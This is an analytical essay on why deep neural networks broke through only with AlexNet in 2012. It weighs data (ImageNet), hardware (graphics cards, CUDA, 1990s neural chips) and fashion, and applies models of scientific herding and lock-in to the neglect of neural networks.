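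A well-funded laboratory could have paid students to label a million photographs, perhaps in 2004 or 2005. The web had fewer pictures then, and there might not have been enough of them for rare categories, but a few hundred categories would have been a good start. Before image search, somebody would have had to find and scan the photographs one by one, which would have cost far more.

### The contests of 2010, 2011 and 2012

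Li's group turned part of ImageNet into a yearly contest, scored by how often the right label was missing from a program's five guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues list the winners:

| Year | Teams | Winner | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC Labs America, with Illinois and Rutgers | hand-designed features and an SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Fisher vectors and SVMs | 25.8% |
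| 2012 | 6 | University of Toronto | AlexNet | 16.4% |

Fisher vectors summarize how small patches of an image differ from a Gaussian mixture fitted to patches from many images. The 2012 runner-up, from Tokyo, used them too and got 26.2% of the images wrong, slightly more than the 2011 winner. Some categories had changed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the older approach was clearly no longer improving quickly. Li had started to wonder whether her critics were right.

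AlexNet's best-known error rate, 15.3%, is for an entry that used extra training photographs. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging five networks lowered this to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs lowered it to 15.3%. A single network trained on the same photographs as the other teams' entries therefore accounted for 8 points of the 10.9-point lead over Tokyo.

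Every team in the contest had the labeled data, but only Hinton's group in Toronto got a large improvement from it. The data was not enough even for neural networks, since the group had needed dropout to beat the best conventional system on the 2010 photographs.

Later contest winners also made far fewer errors without more training data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2017 as 2.25%, about a seventh of AlexNet's. The contest had supplied the same training photographs since 2012. The improvement came from better designs and faster computers, and with the designs of 2017 a network could probably have matched AlexNet using considerably fewer photographs.

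The three years between ImageNet and AlexNet therefore suggest that researchers had been waiting for something outside their control, but they don't show that it was data. A typical laboratory could first afford the necessary computing in about 2010, a year after ImageNet's labeled photographs became available. Because the two arrived so close together, we would expect a short wait whichever one had been holding the field back.

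Part of the three years was also avoidable. No team entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, although graphics cards were good enough for a 2011 entry. According to Hsu, Sutskever saw ImageNet as an opportunity and persuaded Krizhevsky to try it in 2011, and Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting the network. If a few more groups had had the same idea, one of them might have won a year earlier.

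### Datasets and breakthroughs elsewhere in AI

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in 2016 that data had set the pace throughout AI. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he compared the age of the main algorithm behind six famous advances with the age of the main dataset:

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
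| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | under 1 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets, rather than algorithms, had perhaps limited progress.

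The comparison is lopsided because it dates each algorithm from its first version and each dataset from its latest. Watson's documents count as one year old because their latest update came the year before. GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as 25 years old, even though its design was new in 2014 and much more efficient than AlexNet's. Many algorithms would be as young as the data if they were dated by their latest important change.

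The comparison leaves out hardware. Krizhevsky's graphics cards had been on sale for less than two years when AlexNet won, so by the same reasoning they would explain the win better than ImageNet does. Deep Blue's strength came much more from special chips that examined about 200 million positions per second than from its collection of old games.

Some of the cases are doubtful for other reasons. Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 speech recognizer as reaching human level, but the best systems in the 1998 broadcast news test still got more than 13% of the words wrong. The Atari collection was a set of games, and the program produced its own training data by playing them.

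We also can't learn from six famous successes how often a good dataset led to nothing. The telephone recordings behind the 2011 result in speech recognition dated from the early 1990s, so the data existed for nearly twenty years before networks and computers could make full use of it. A proper test would require listing datasets when they came out and seeing what followed. The six cases make it plausible that fresh data often helps, but they are poor evidence that a lack of it was the main limit.

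### Was the shortage of data itself neglect?

Researchers could have had more labeled photographs, but most did not want them enough to pay for the labeling. A few months into the ImageNet project, a mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. She later said "people did not believe in data" before ImageNet. The 2009 CVPR conference accepted her group's paper only as a poster.

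Money was also hard to find. Li has said that all her federal grant applications for the project failed. The acknowledgments in the 2009 paper are consistent with this. They list research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo, and only one federal grant, held by her colleague Kai Li. Judging by its number, that grant probably dates from 2005, before the project began.

The lack of interest in much larger datasets was partly justified. The chapter *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* says that vision researchers thought a slightly bigger or cleaner dataset mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. But they doubted that a dataset a hundred times as large would be worth the trouble, and with the methods they used, it often wasn't. Li's 2010 slides report that training even simple SVMs on 10,000 categories took about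 a year of processor time, and a better version took six years. The more accurate kernel SVMs, which were slow to train on large datasets, would have been impractical.

Small datasets and the methods that suited them therefore reinforced each other. If the standard test supplies 30 images per category, the successful methods will be those that learn from 30 images, and people who use them have little reason to label a thousand. Li's own earlier research was on learning a category from one or a few images. The same slides include a warning about judging methods on small tests, because SVMs and a simpler method that compares each image with its nearest neighbors changed places in the ranking as the number of categories grew.

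A larger neural network community would have had more reason to collect photographs, since its methods kept improving with more examples. Neural network researchers did build datasets, including NORB from LeCun's group and CIFAR-10 from Hinton's. But they built them for the computers they had, and in 2004 most of them lacked the computing power to train a network that could learn from a million photographs. Li, who built the much larger ImageNet, was hardly thinking about neural networks.

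Until about 2004, the main obstacle to building a large set of labeled photographs was that the web did not yet supply enough pictures. After that, somebody could have built one two to five years before ImageNet, and the main obstacle was that almost nobody thought it worth doing. With such a set by 2007, a group that could afford an expensive cluster could have developed AlexNet in about 2008. A typical laboratory would have saved little time, because the graphics cards it needed were still about three years away.

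## Did the available hardware decide which research was popular?

Gamers paid for the development of the graphics cards that made AlexNet affordable. If neural networks became practical only when another industry happened to produce the right chip, their rivals may have won in the 1990s partly by luck. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, writes that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She thinks deep neural networks may be the clearest case of an idea that lost.

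### Hooker's argument

For decades, general-purpose processors became faster so predictably that chip makers had little reason to build anything else. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a special chip designed to be ten times as fast as current ones would lose its lead in five years, and designing it would take two or three of those years. Researchers therefore had to use processors that weren't designed for their work.

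According to Hooker, these processors were poorly suited to neural networks. Training a network involves multiplying large tables of weights, which a processor can fetch from memory only at a limited rate. Suppose a processor can do 6 billion FLOP/s but its memory delivers only 750 million weights per second. If it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition before fetching the next, it does 1.5 billion FLOP/s and is idle three quarters of the time.

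Engineers built special machines, but these had no shared software and no mass market to pay for better versions. In the 2000s, a few researchers noticed that graphics chips could do many simple calculations at once. Hooker compares Google's 2012 network, which ran on 16,000 processor cores, with another group's work a year later, which did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

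Hooker makes a similar argument about software. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that are good for logical rules but awkward for neural networks. According to Hooker, neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab in 1992, and no good free libraries until the 2000s.

In Hooker's account, the available hardware favored symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as logical rules. But by Hooker's dates, symbolic AI was the mainstream only until the mid-1980s, so it can hardly explain why people left neural networks ten years later. Many left for support vector machines (SVMs), which did not obviously suit ordinary processors better. SVMs needed more computation than convolutional networks did, both to read digits and to train on NORB's images of toys. The timing is also wrong for an explanation based on software,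 since Matlab arrived shortly before interest in neural networks began to fall.

A better argument that hardware favored the rivals, which Hooker does not make, is that cheap clusters had fast processors but slow connections. To sort images into 1,000 categories, researchers typically trained a separate SVM for each category, and 1,000 machines could do this without exchanging any data. Gaussian mixtures were almost as easy to divide among machines, but a large neural network was much harder. A laboratory could therefore use its whole cluster for the popular methods, but only a small part of it for one network.

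### Was it impossible to train deep networks?

Hooker's claim that on ordinary processors "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers" is false if taken literally. LeNet-5 had seven layers and was trained on one ordinary processor. The Google network in Hooker's own example ran on ordinary processors, and System X could have trained AlexNet in less than four weeks.

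Memory was also less of an obstacle than she suggests. A convolutional filter's 25 weights easily fit in a processor's cache, so the processor can apply them at hundreds of positions without fetching them again. Training in batches also lets the processor reuse weights. If the processor in the example above uses each weight for 128 photographs before fetching the next, memory no longer limits its speed.

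*Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication* (Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan, 2004) found that even nearly optimal programs for graphics cards were much less efficient than good programs for ordinary processors. The cards could do more arithmetic in each clock cycle, but they ran short of data because they fetched less from their nearest cache. Hooker cites this paper as an early example of using graphics cards for deep networks, but its result counts against her claim that ordinary processors were a terrible match for multiplying matrices.

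Hardware partly decided which research was popular, because most laboratories could not train large networks often enough to find out what worked. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that a typical workstation of the 1990s managed about 10 million FLOP/s and that training a simple convolutional network could take weeks. But researchers would wait that long only if they expected a good result, so their opinion of the method also mattered.

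LeCun thinks hardware also limited what people imagined. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers used units that were either on or off, largely because this let them replace slow multiplications with additions. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. By LeCun's account, these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-adds per second, which is one reason backpropagation did not catch on until the late 1980s. This is a more convincing example of a hardware lottery than the 1990s, because the available machines made a whole kind of network look pointless.

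### The neural chips of the 1990s

There were dozens of attempts to build suitable hardware before graphics cards, although Hooker's story could give the impression that nobody had built any. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, lists machines from Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and many smaller companies. LeCun describes two chips from Bell Labs, and the Computer History Museum, WikiChip and Tech Monitor describe two from Intel.

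| Chip | Maker | Size | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETANN, 1989 | Intel | 64 units, 10,240 weights | 2 billion connections per second |
| Net32k, early 1990s | Bell Labs | 256 units, 32,768 weights | 320 billion connections per second |
| ANNA, early 1990s | Bell Labs | 64 units, 4,096 weights | 4 billion connections per second |
| Ni1000, 1993 | Intel and Nestor | 1,024 units | 20 billion operations per second |

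These chips were very fast for their time. ANNA ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times as fast as the best workstations, and read zip codes with about the same accuracy. Tech Monitor reported that the Ni1000 could recognize thousands of characters per second, compared with 10 to 100 for a personal computer.

Both Bell Labs chips came close to commercial use in machines that read envelopes and checks, but the developers eventually chose software running on standard signal-processing chips. LeCun concludes that the speed of the whole system matters much more than the raw speed of the chip. By his figures, ANNA ran 130,000 connections in a millisecond, or 130 million per second, which is about 3% of its top speed. A check reader also has to find the amount and separate the digits. If the network takes 80% of the running time, making it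 500 times as fast makes the whole machine only about five times as fast. Within two years, reprogrammable chips that anyone could buy were running convolutional networks as fast as ANNA.

The chips also did little for research, where training was the slow part. ANNA stored each weight with six-bit accuracy, which allows only 64 values, so rounding would have wiped out most of the small corrections made in training. This made ANNA useful mainly for networks that an ordinary computer had already trained. The chips also held so few weights that AlexNet's would have filled nearly 6,000 ETANNs.

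Few people bought neural network chips. The Computer History Museum mentions an attempt to build a missile seeker around Intel's ETANN, and quotes the columnist John C. Dvorak as writing that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing". Pen-Based Computing's *Nestor and Intel Show Neural Net "Recognition Accelerator"* (1993) reported that Intel and Nestor had delivered the Ni1000 to two US military research agencies. Such customers could pay for a first chip, but unlike the gamers who came later, they could not pay for a better one every year or two.

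Some of the machines were more flexible. MANTRA I, a Swiss machine, performed matrix operations on a grid of up to 1,600 small processors, which Computer Architecture Today compares to today's AI chips. Engineers of the early 1990s therefore understood quite well what kind of machine neural networks needed, but they lacked customers.

The order of events fits poorly with the view that hardware decided which research was popular. Companies built chips for neural networks because the research was already popular, and interest faded even though the chips existed.

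### What CUDA changed

In November 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, with what it called the first C compiler for a graphics card, and promised speeds up to 100 times those of traditional approaches (Nvidia, 2006). A public test version followed in February 2007. According to The Next Platform, Ian Buck, now a vice president at Nvidia, remembers tests in 2003 in which graphics cards already beat ordinary processors. The work would have stopped there, according to the article, without a proper way to program the cards.

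Ease of programming mattered so much because much of research is trying variations. When programmers had to express their calculations as drawing, trying a different network meant rewriting some of the drawing programs. CUDA made this an ordinary change to a C program, which a graduate student could make and test.

Nvidia developed CUDA deliberately for scientific and technical computing, so Hooker is only partly right to call the graphics card a fluke. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) describe how graphics chips gained features that scientists needed, such as simpler programming and more precise arithmetic. The resulting chips also suited neural networks, but by accident. NVIDIA (2007) gave oil and gas exploration, bioscience and finance as examples of what CUDA was for, and a 2008 article in ACM Queue listed uses in chemistry, sorting, searching and physics. Neural network researchers were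 too few to be an obvious market.

Free software later affected which research was popular. Krizhevsky's team released AlexNet's code, which included the tricks needed to make convolutional networks work, so other people could repeat the result without rediscovering those tricks. LeCun recalls that within two years almost everyone in computer vision used convolutional networks. He thinks that before the release, research was arguably limited to what was easy to program in Matlab.

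But software alone did not create interest. LeCun and Bottou released Lush, their neural network program, for free in 2002, but LeCun writes that few people were interested by then. Free code seems to have done little to spread neural networks until they won a famous contest, and then to have spread them quickly.

### Karpathy's infrastructure view

Rebuilding the 1989 digit reader led Andrej Karpathy to give most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, or who built Google's image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. In his view, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the final assembly. He could not think of any single thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. The best he could suggest was to support large organizations that keep improving the hardware and software everyone uses.

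He is probably right that no one could have built AlexNet ten years earlier, since no single laboratory could have filled the web with photographs or made the computers of 2002 faster. Building it in about 2008 would mostly have taken a group willing to pay for labeled photographs and an expensive cluster.

Some of the improvements on Karpathy's list, such as faster chips and larger hard drives, would have happened without neural networks because other customers paid for them. ImageNet and AlexNet existed because a handful of people wanted them, and could have come earlier or later with different people. Infrastructure limits how early such work can succeed, but it succeeds that early only if someone is trying at the time.

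### Did fashion come first?

Yuille and Liu attribute the waves of interest in neural networks partly to intellectual fashion. They trace the 1980s wave to disappointment with symbolic AI, among other things, and its decline to the rise of SVMs and kernel methods. They also worry that university courses follow fashion and leave out older techniques until somebody rediscovers them. A student in 2005 who had never heard of convolutional networks would not have trained one, however powerful the available computers were. But Yuille and Liu also write that people did not appreciate the strengths of neural networks until big datasets and powerful computers arrived.

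In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli argue that there is no neutral way to decide which kind of model is best. The winner can depend on how many examples the test supplies, and people committed to a method tend to prefer conditions that suit it. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet showed that neural networks were good and also led people to judge methods by how well they did with large amounts of data and computing.

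They call that choice a matter of values because it has drawbacks that an error rate doesn't measure. A field that judges methods this way favors rich companies, uses more energy and has a reason to collect more personal data. Someone who cared most about those drawbacks could reasonably have preferred a less accurate but cheaper method.

Historically, their argument applies at least as well to the years before 2012, when standard tests such as Caltech-101 had few examples, which favored SVMs. It is less convincing about ImageNet. Li had not built it for neural networks, and AlexNet won by a wide margin in a contest that conventional methods had won twice. Values may decide whether accuracy on photographs is worth what it takes to achieve, but they do not account for AlexNet's win.

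Mistaken beliefs may also have influenced which research was popular. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) call the hardware lottery an incomplete explanation. They point out that researchers misapplied statistical theory and concluded that large networks were bound to memorize their examples, which kept the field working on small models. This mistake was a separate cause from fashion or a lack of hardware, though faster computers would have made the belief easier to test.

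### How hardware and popularity feed each other

Dotan and Milli also describe how people committed to a popular method collect the data it needs, buy suitable computers and write software for it, which makes the method work better and attracts more people. After deep learning took off, Google and Facebook released free libraries for it, and Nvidia began advertising graphics cards for training neural networks. Google also designed its own chip. Dean (2022) says in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that it outperformed the processors and graphics cards of its day by a factor of 10 to 100, in both speed and work done per watt.

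Neural networks went through the same process in reverse in the 1990s. As interest fell, neural chips lost their most likely buyers and LeCun's software lost its most likely users. Anyone who still wanted to train a network had to use an ordinary workstation and home-made programs, which was another reason to work on something else. This process can clearly magnify a small initial advantage, though how a field gets stuck this way is a question for formal models.

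The available hardware now holds back other ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics cards and Google's chips, which suit large matrix multiplications. A researcher who tries one today may reject it for being too slow, whatever its merits.

### What would tell them apart

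Hardware improved and neural networks became more popular together after 2012, so that trend alone cannot show which came first. Cases where one was present without the other are more useful.

If cost was the obstacle, rich organizations should have tried large networks as soon as they could pay for them. Jeff Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training networks with many processors at once, convinced that 64 of them would make a big difference. He now thinks it took about a million times the computing power of 1990, which became available from about 2008. Dean joined Google in 1999 and helped build its computing systems. Google must have had far more processors than System X well before 2011, and Dean, by then a senior engineer there, had once been convinced that networks only needed more computing power. Yet Google's first system for training very large networks dates from the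 early 2010s. Hardware can hardly explain that delay, though by Dean's dates it lasted only about three years.

Vision researchers were evidently willing to use years of processor time on a method they believed in. Li's group used six years of it on one set of SVMs, roughly half of what AlexNet would have needed, although the tasks were different and the SVMs were much easier to divide among machines.

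After 2009, anyone could buy a suitable graphics card. LeCun says that convolutional networks then set records in labeling scenes and detecting pedestrians, but that the vision community largely ignored them. Dotan and Milli say the same of the Swiss group's contest wins before ImageNet. A lack of hardware cannot explain why people ignored results that others had already obtained. Small datasets might explain it, since many vision researchers doubted that success on them would carry over to harder problems.

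Companies kept using neural networks to read documents throughout the years when the networks were out of fashion elsewhere. The images were small enough for the computers of the 1990s to process. If fashion had been the main thing holding neural networks back, companies should have used them less for reading documents too.

The records of the national supercomputer centers might provide a better test. If researchers applied for time to train large networks between 2003 and 2008 and the centers turned them down, then lack of access to hardware was holding the field back. If hardly anyone applied, most researchers either did not think large networks were worth trying or did not know they could apply.

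## How can capable researchers neglect a good idea for years?

Most researchers choose a subject partly by looking at what their colleagues work on, which is sensible because colleagues know things they don't. A researcher who never considered training a large network was therefore not necessarily lazy or prejudiced. Economists and philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of people choosing this way, and in several of them a community of sensible people settles on the worse of two ideas and stays there.

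### Copying other people's choices

Two 1992 papers independently explained how rational people can end up copying one another: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade starts when other people's choices outweigh a person's private evidence, so she copies them regardless of that evidence.

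Suppose researchers choose, one after another, between two methods, one of which is better. Each has run their own experiment, which has a 60% chance of pointing to the better method. They can see which methods earlier researchers chose, but not what those researchers' experiments showed. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first researcher follows her own experiment. If the second researcher's experiment agrees with her choice, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. This gives the following probabilities:

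| First experiment | Second experiment | Both choose the better method | Both choose the worse method | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36% | | |
| Right | Wrong | 12% | | 12% |
| Wrong | Right | | 12% | 12% |
| Wrong | Wrong | | 16% | |
| Total | | 48% | 28% | 24% |

If the first two researchers agree, the third copies them even when her own experiment points the other way. Her result cancels the first researcher's, so the second researcher's choice decides hers. Because she would have made the same choice whatever her result, the fourth researcher learns nothing from it. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If the first two disagree, the third is in the same position as the first.

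So the process repeats until some pair agrees. Each pair has a 76% chance of agreeing, including a 28% chance of agreeing on the worse method. The chance that everyone ends up copying the worse method is therefore 0.28/0.76, or about 37%.

That is hardly better than the 40% error rate of someone who ignores everybody else. If 101 researchers had shown each other their results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. The exact figure for a cascade depends on details such as what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the version in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), they follow their own experiment instead of tossing a coin. This makes the second choice more informative and lowers the chance of a wrong cascade to 31%.

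A slightly better-informed leader can make a wrong cascade more likely. If the first researcher's experiment is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second researcher always defers to her. Everyone then copies one person, who is wrong 39% of the time. If her experiment is right only 59% of the time, the second researcher uses his own evidence, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 34%.

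Scientists publish their results as well as their choices, so the model fits them imperfectly. But nobody has time to check everything. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory, and they expect a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. Researchers also rarely publish their failures. A student in 2002 could see that hardly anyone worked on neural networks, but couldn't tell how many people had tried them and failed and how many had never tried them.

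### Dividing a community between two methods

A community can also neglect an idea when everyone has the same evidence and judges it correctly. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and "they are still working on the problem" because only guesswork would have solved it.

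Kitcher supposes that n researchers using a method succeed with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how much each extra person helps. Take 100 chemists, with p at 60% for X-rays and 30% for model building. Let k be 0.05, so each new person closes about 5% of the gap that remains. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method can work, so the chances of success simply add up.

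| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Model building | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| A planner divides them | 57 | 43 | 83% |

The planner sends many people to the less promising method because the 58th person on X-rays adds very little. Selfish chemists get almost as good a result if there is a prize for the discovery and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model building has a 1.5% chance, so somebody switches, and others follow until switching no longer improves their chances.

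In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by the philosopher Michael Strevens, explains this custom as a way of spreading researchers over different programs. It works well because society gains little from discovering the same thing twice. Strevens was less optimistic in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which looks at how a program can attract far more researchers than it should. Competition for credit may reduce this herding, but some remains if researchers are biased towards the program from the start.

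The people who stayed with neural networks did eventually get credit for being first, but AlexNet came 23 years after the digit reader. Doctoral students need publications within a few years, so even a large reward that distant does little to attract them.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people. Suppose a method reaches its full potential with 20 researchers, but the first few achieve very little. With the same 60% and 30% prospects, a lone model builder has a 0.2% chance of the prize under Kitcher's formula for this case, compared with 0.6% for staying with X-rays. So nobody switches alone, even though ten who switched together would each have a 1.5% chance. Kitcher's remedy is for laboratory directors to take their students with them when they switch.

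This fits the neural network researchers quite well. The Canadian program that Hinton started in 2004 gave a scattered group some of the benefits of a larger one. But by Hinton's account, LeCun could not persuade his own students to enter the ImageNet contest, so a director does not always have the authority Kitcher's remedy requires.

The same mathematics sometimes supports putting everyone on one method. If each extra chemist in the first example closed only 0.5% of the remaining gap instead of 5%, the planner should assign all 100 to X-rays. Neural networks for photographs may have been a similar case in 1995, when more people could have achieved little without faster computers.

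### Sharing results too quickly

*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) reports simulations in which a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. The simulations use a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced in 1998.

In a hypothetical example, ten doctors can choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old treatment's success rate, but not whether the new one's is 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment looks better to her, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Because the old treatment's success rate is already known, only results from the new one are informative. If all ten doctors give up the new treatment, they will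 never find out that it was better.

With such a small difference, the new treatment succeeds with fewer than 500 of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. If every doctor hears about every result, a few unlucky batches can lead all ten to abandon the treatment at once. If the doctors sit in a ring and each hears only from her two neighbors, a few will probably miss the bad results and keep using it. Their later results can then persuade the others to return to it.

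Something similar happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none. The result was wrong, but it helped persuade most doctors that bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial explanation in the 1980s.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations with other numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. They compared a ring with a network in which everyone hears everything. When the new treatment had a success rate of 51%, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above it disappeared, because at 52.5% a single batch of 1,000 is misleading only about 5% of the time, and ten batches together almost never are.

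Larger communities also gained little when doctors saw fewer of each other's results. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. The ring reached it 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies for hard problems, such as requiring more data before anyone decides or having some researchers keep testing both options. They also describe Zollman's 2010 work, in which people with extreme initial opinions protect the community because they are slow to change their minds.

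In this model, stubborn people like Hinton and LeCun are useful even if they are more confident than the evidence warrants, and so are isolated groups. Researchers in document recognition, for example, kept using neural networks after most others had stopped, and they preserved some of the know-how.

The model is less convincing as an explanation of why the others stopped. On handwritten digits, the difference between the best networks and the best SVMs was small enough that luck could explain part of it. On NORB's photographs of toys, however, the SVM made about six times as many errors as the network. When the difference is that large, which researchers talk to each other hardly matters, provided somebody runs the test and others look at the result.

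### When popularity makes a method better

Unlike the models so far, Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes technologies that improve as more people adopt them.

Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 points and the other half prefer B by 10 points. They arrive in random order, and each purchase makes that technology worth one point more to everyone who comes later. At first people buy what they prefer. Once one technology is 11 purchases ahead, even people who preferred the other one choose it, and its lead can only grow. This happens after 121 purchases on average, and which technology wins is a matter of luck. After another 1,000 purchases, the loser would have to improve by about 1,000 points to win anyone back.

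SVMs benefited from their popularity in much this way. Each new user was a possible teacher, reviewer or software author, while neural networks were losing such people. This kind of lock-in differs from a cascade mainly in how it ends because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, it gets stronger with every new user, whereas a cascade doesn't.

In the 60% example, two matching choices make it 63% likely that the method is better. Later copying adds no information, so the probability is still 63% after a thousand people have joined. A single published experiment with 60% accuracy and the opposite result would lower it to 53%. The next researcher whose own experiment also disagreed would then stop following the others.

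### Judging newcomers

Established scientists also decide who gets a job. In *Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* (2018), Akerlof and Michaillat model a field in which tenured researchers favor candidates who share their approach. Whether the worse approach persists depends on the probability that an unbiased committee would turn down a candidate who follows it, which they call power.

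Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of tenured researchers follow the worse approach, and so do 90% of tenure candidates, because students learn from their teachers. One randomly chosen tenured researcher judges each candidate. Judges accept 60% of candidates from their own side and 30% from the other, but evidence against the worse approach lowers its candidates' chances by five percentage points. Candidates who follow the better approach then succeed 33% of the time, and the others 52%. Only 6.6% of the newly tenured follow the better approach, so its share falls below the original 10% even though the evidence favors it.

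If the evidence lowers the chances of the worse approach's candidates by 30 points, they succeed only 27% of the time. The better approach then makes up 12% of the newly tenured and starts to grow. If the two sides had started out equal in size, even the weak evidence would have been enough, since 45% of the better approach's candidates would have succeeded, compared with 40% of the worse approach's. A false approach can therefore survive because it was popular earlier, until someone finds a more decisive test.

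ImageNet let computer vision researchers test what a large neural network could do, which Caltech-101 was too small to show. But the model concerns change through the slow replacement of people, and critics such as Andrew Zisserman were soon building neural networks themselves. Many established researchers evidently did not have to retire before the field could change.

### What happens when a star dies

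*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests whether leading scientists hold back new ideas. Of the roughly 13,000 elite life scientists it identifies, 452 died while still active, and it compares their small fields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. Such a death has little to do with how promising a field is, so any later difference between the two groups of fields is probably an effect of the death.

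The star's former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the field after the star died. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. These researchers often came from other fields and drew on different earlier work.

Few of the stars were themselves in a position to block papers or grants when they died. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they did not want to challenge a leader in the field, or because the star's collaborators still controlled access to it. These outsiders resemble the students who avoided neural networks even though no one had rejected their papers.

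An 8% increase is still small compared with computer vision's almost complete switch to neural networks after AlexNet, and that switch did not depend on anyone's death. AlexNet does resemble these cases in one way, since its makers came to vision from another field, machine learning.

The size of a field may also matter. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analyzed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000.

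The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans estimated that the correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was about 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They attribute this to readers falling back on well-known papers when there are too many new ones, which makes it hard for a new idea to gain attention gradually.

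Chu and Evans's results are correlations, and citations are an imperfect measure of progress, since a field may keep citing an old paper because it was right. Field size is also a poor explanation for the neglect of neural networks, because machine learning was small around 2000 and adopted them while it was growing. The results would be a better reason to worry about ideas that compete with neural networks now.

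### How quickly opinion changed after 2012

The rapid change after AlexNet looks like the end of an informational cascade. Many vision researchers had no strong evidence of their own against convolutional networks. If LeCun is right that only a handful of people at the Florence workshop knew what a convolutional network was, most had just followed their colleagues. People who hold a view for that reason can drop it quickly when good evidence arrives.

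But a cascade should have broken sooner, since even weak public evidence can break one. The NORB comparison appeared at the main vision conference in 2004, and the Swiss group began winning image contests in 2011, yet the field hardly changed. Perhaps most researchers did not notice these results, or doubted that results on toys and small datasets would carry over to real photographs. If so, the obstacle was how researchers judged the evidence, which the cascade model leaves out. AlexNet's win was also strong evidence, so the rapid response to it does not show that earlier opinion was fragile.

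Lock-in is harder to reconcile with such a rapid change. Vision researchers had spent years on hand-designed features and the software to compute them, but largely gave them up in about two years. By then, cheap graphics cards and Krizhevsky's free code had made switching easy, so lock-in may have mattered more in 2005 than in 2012.

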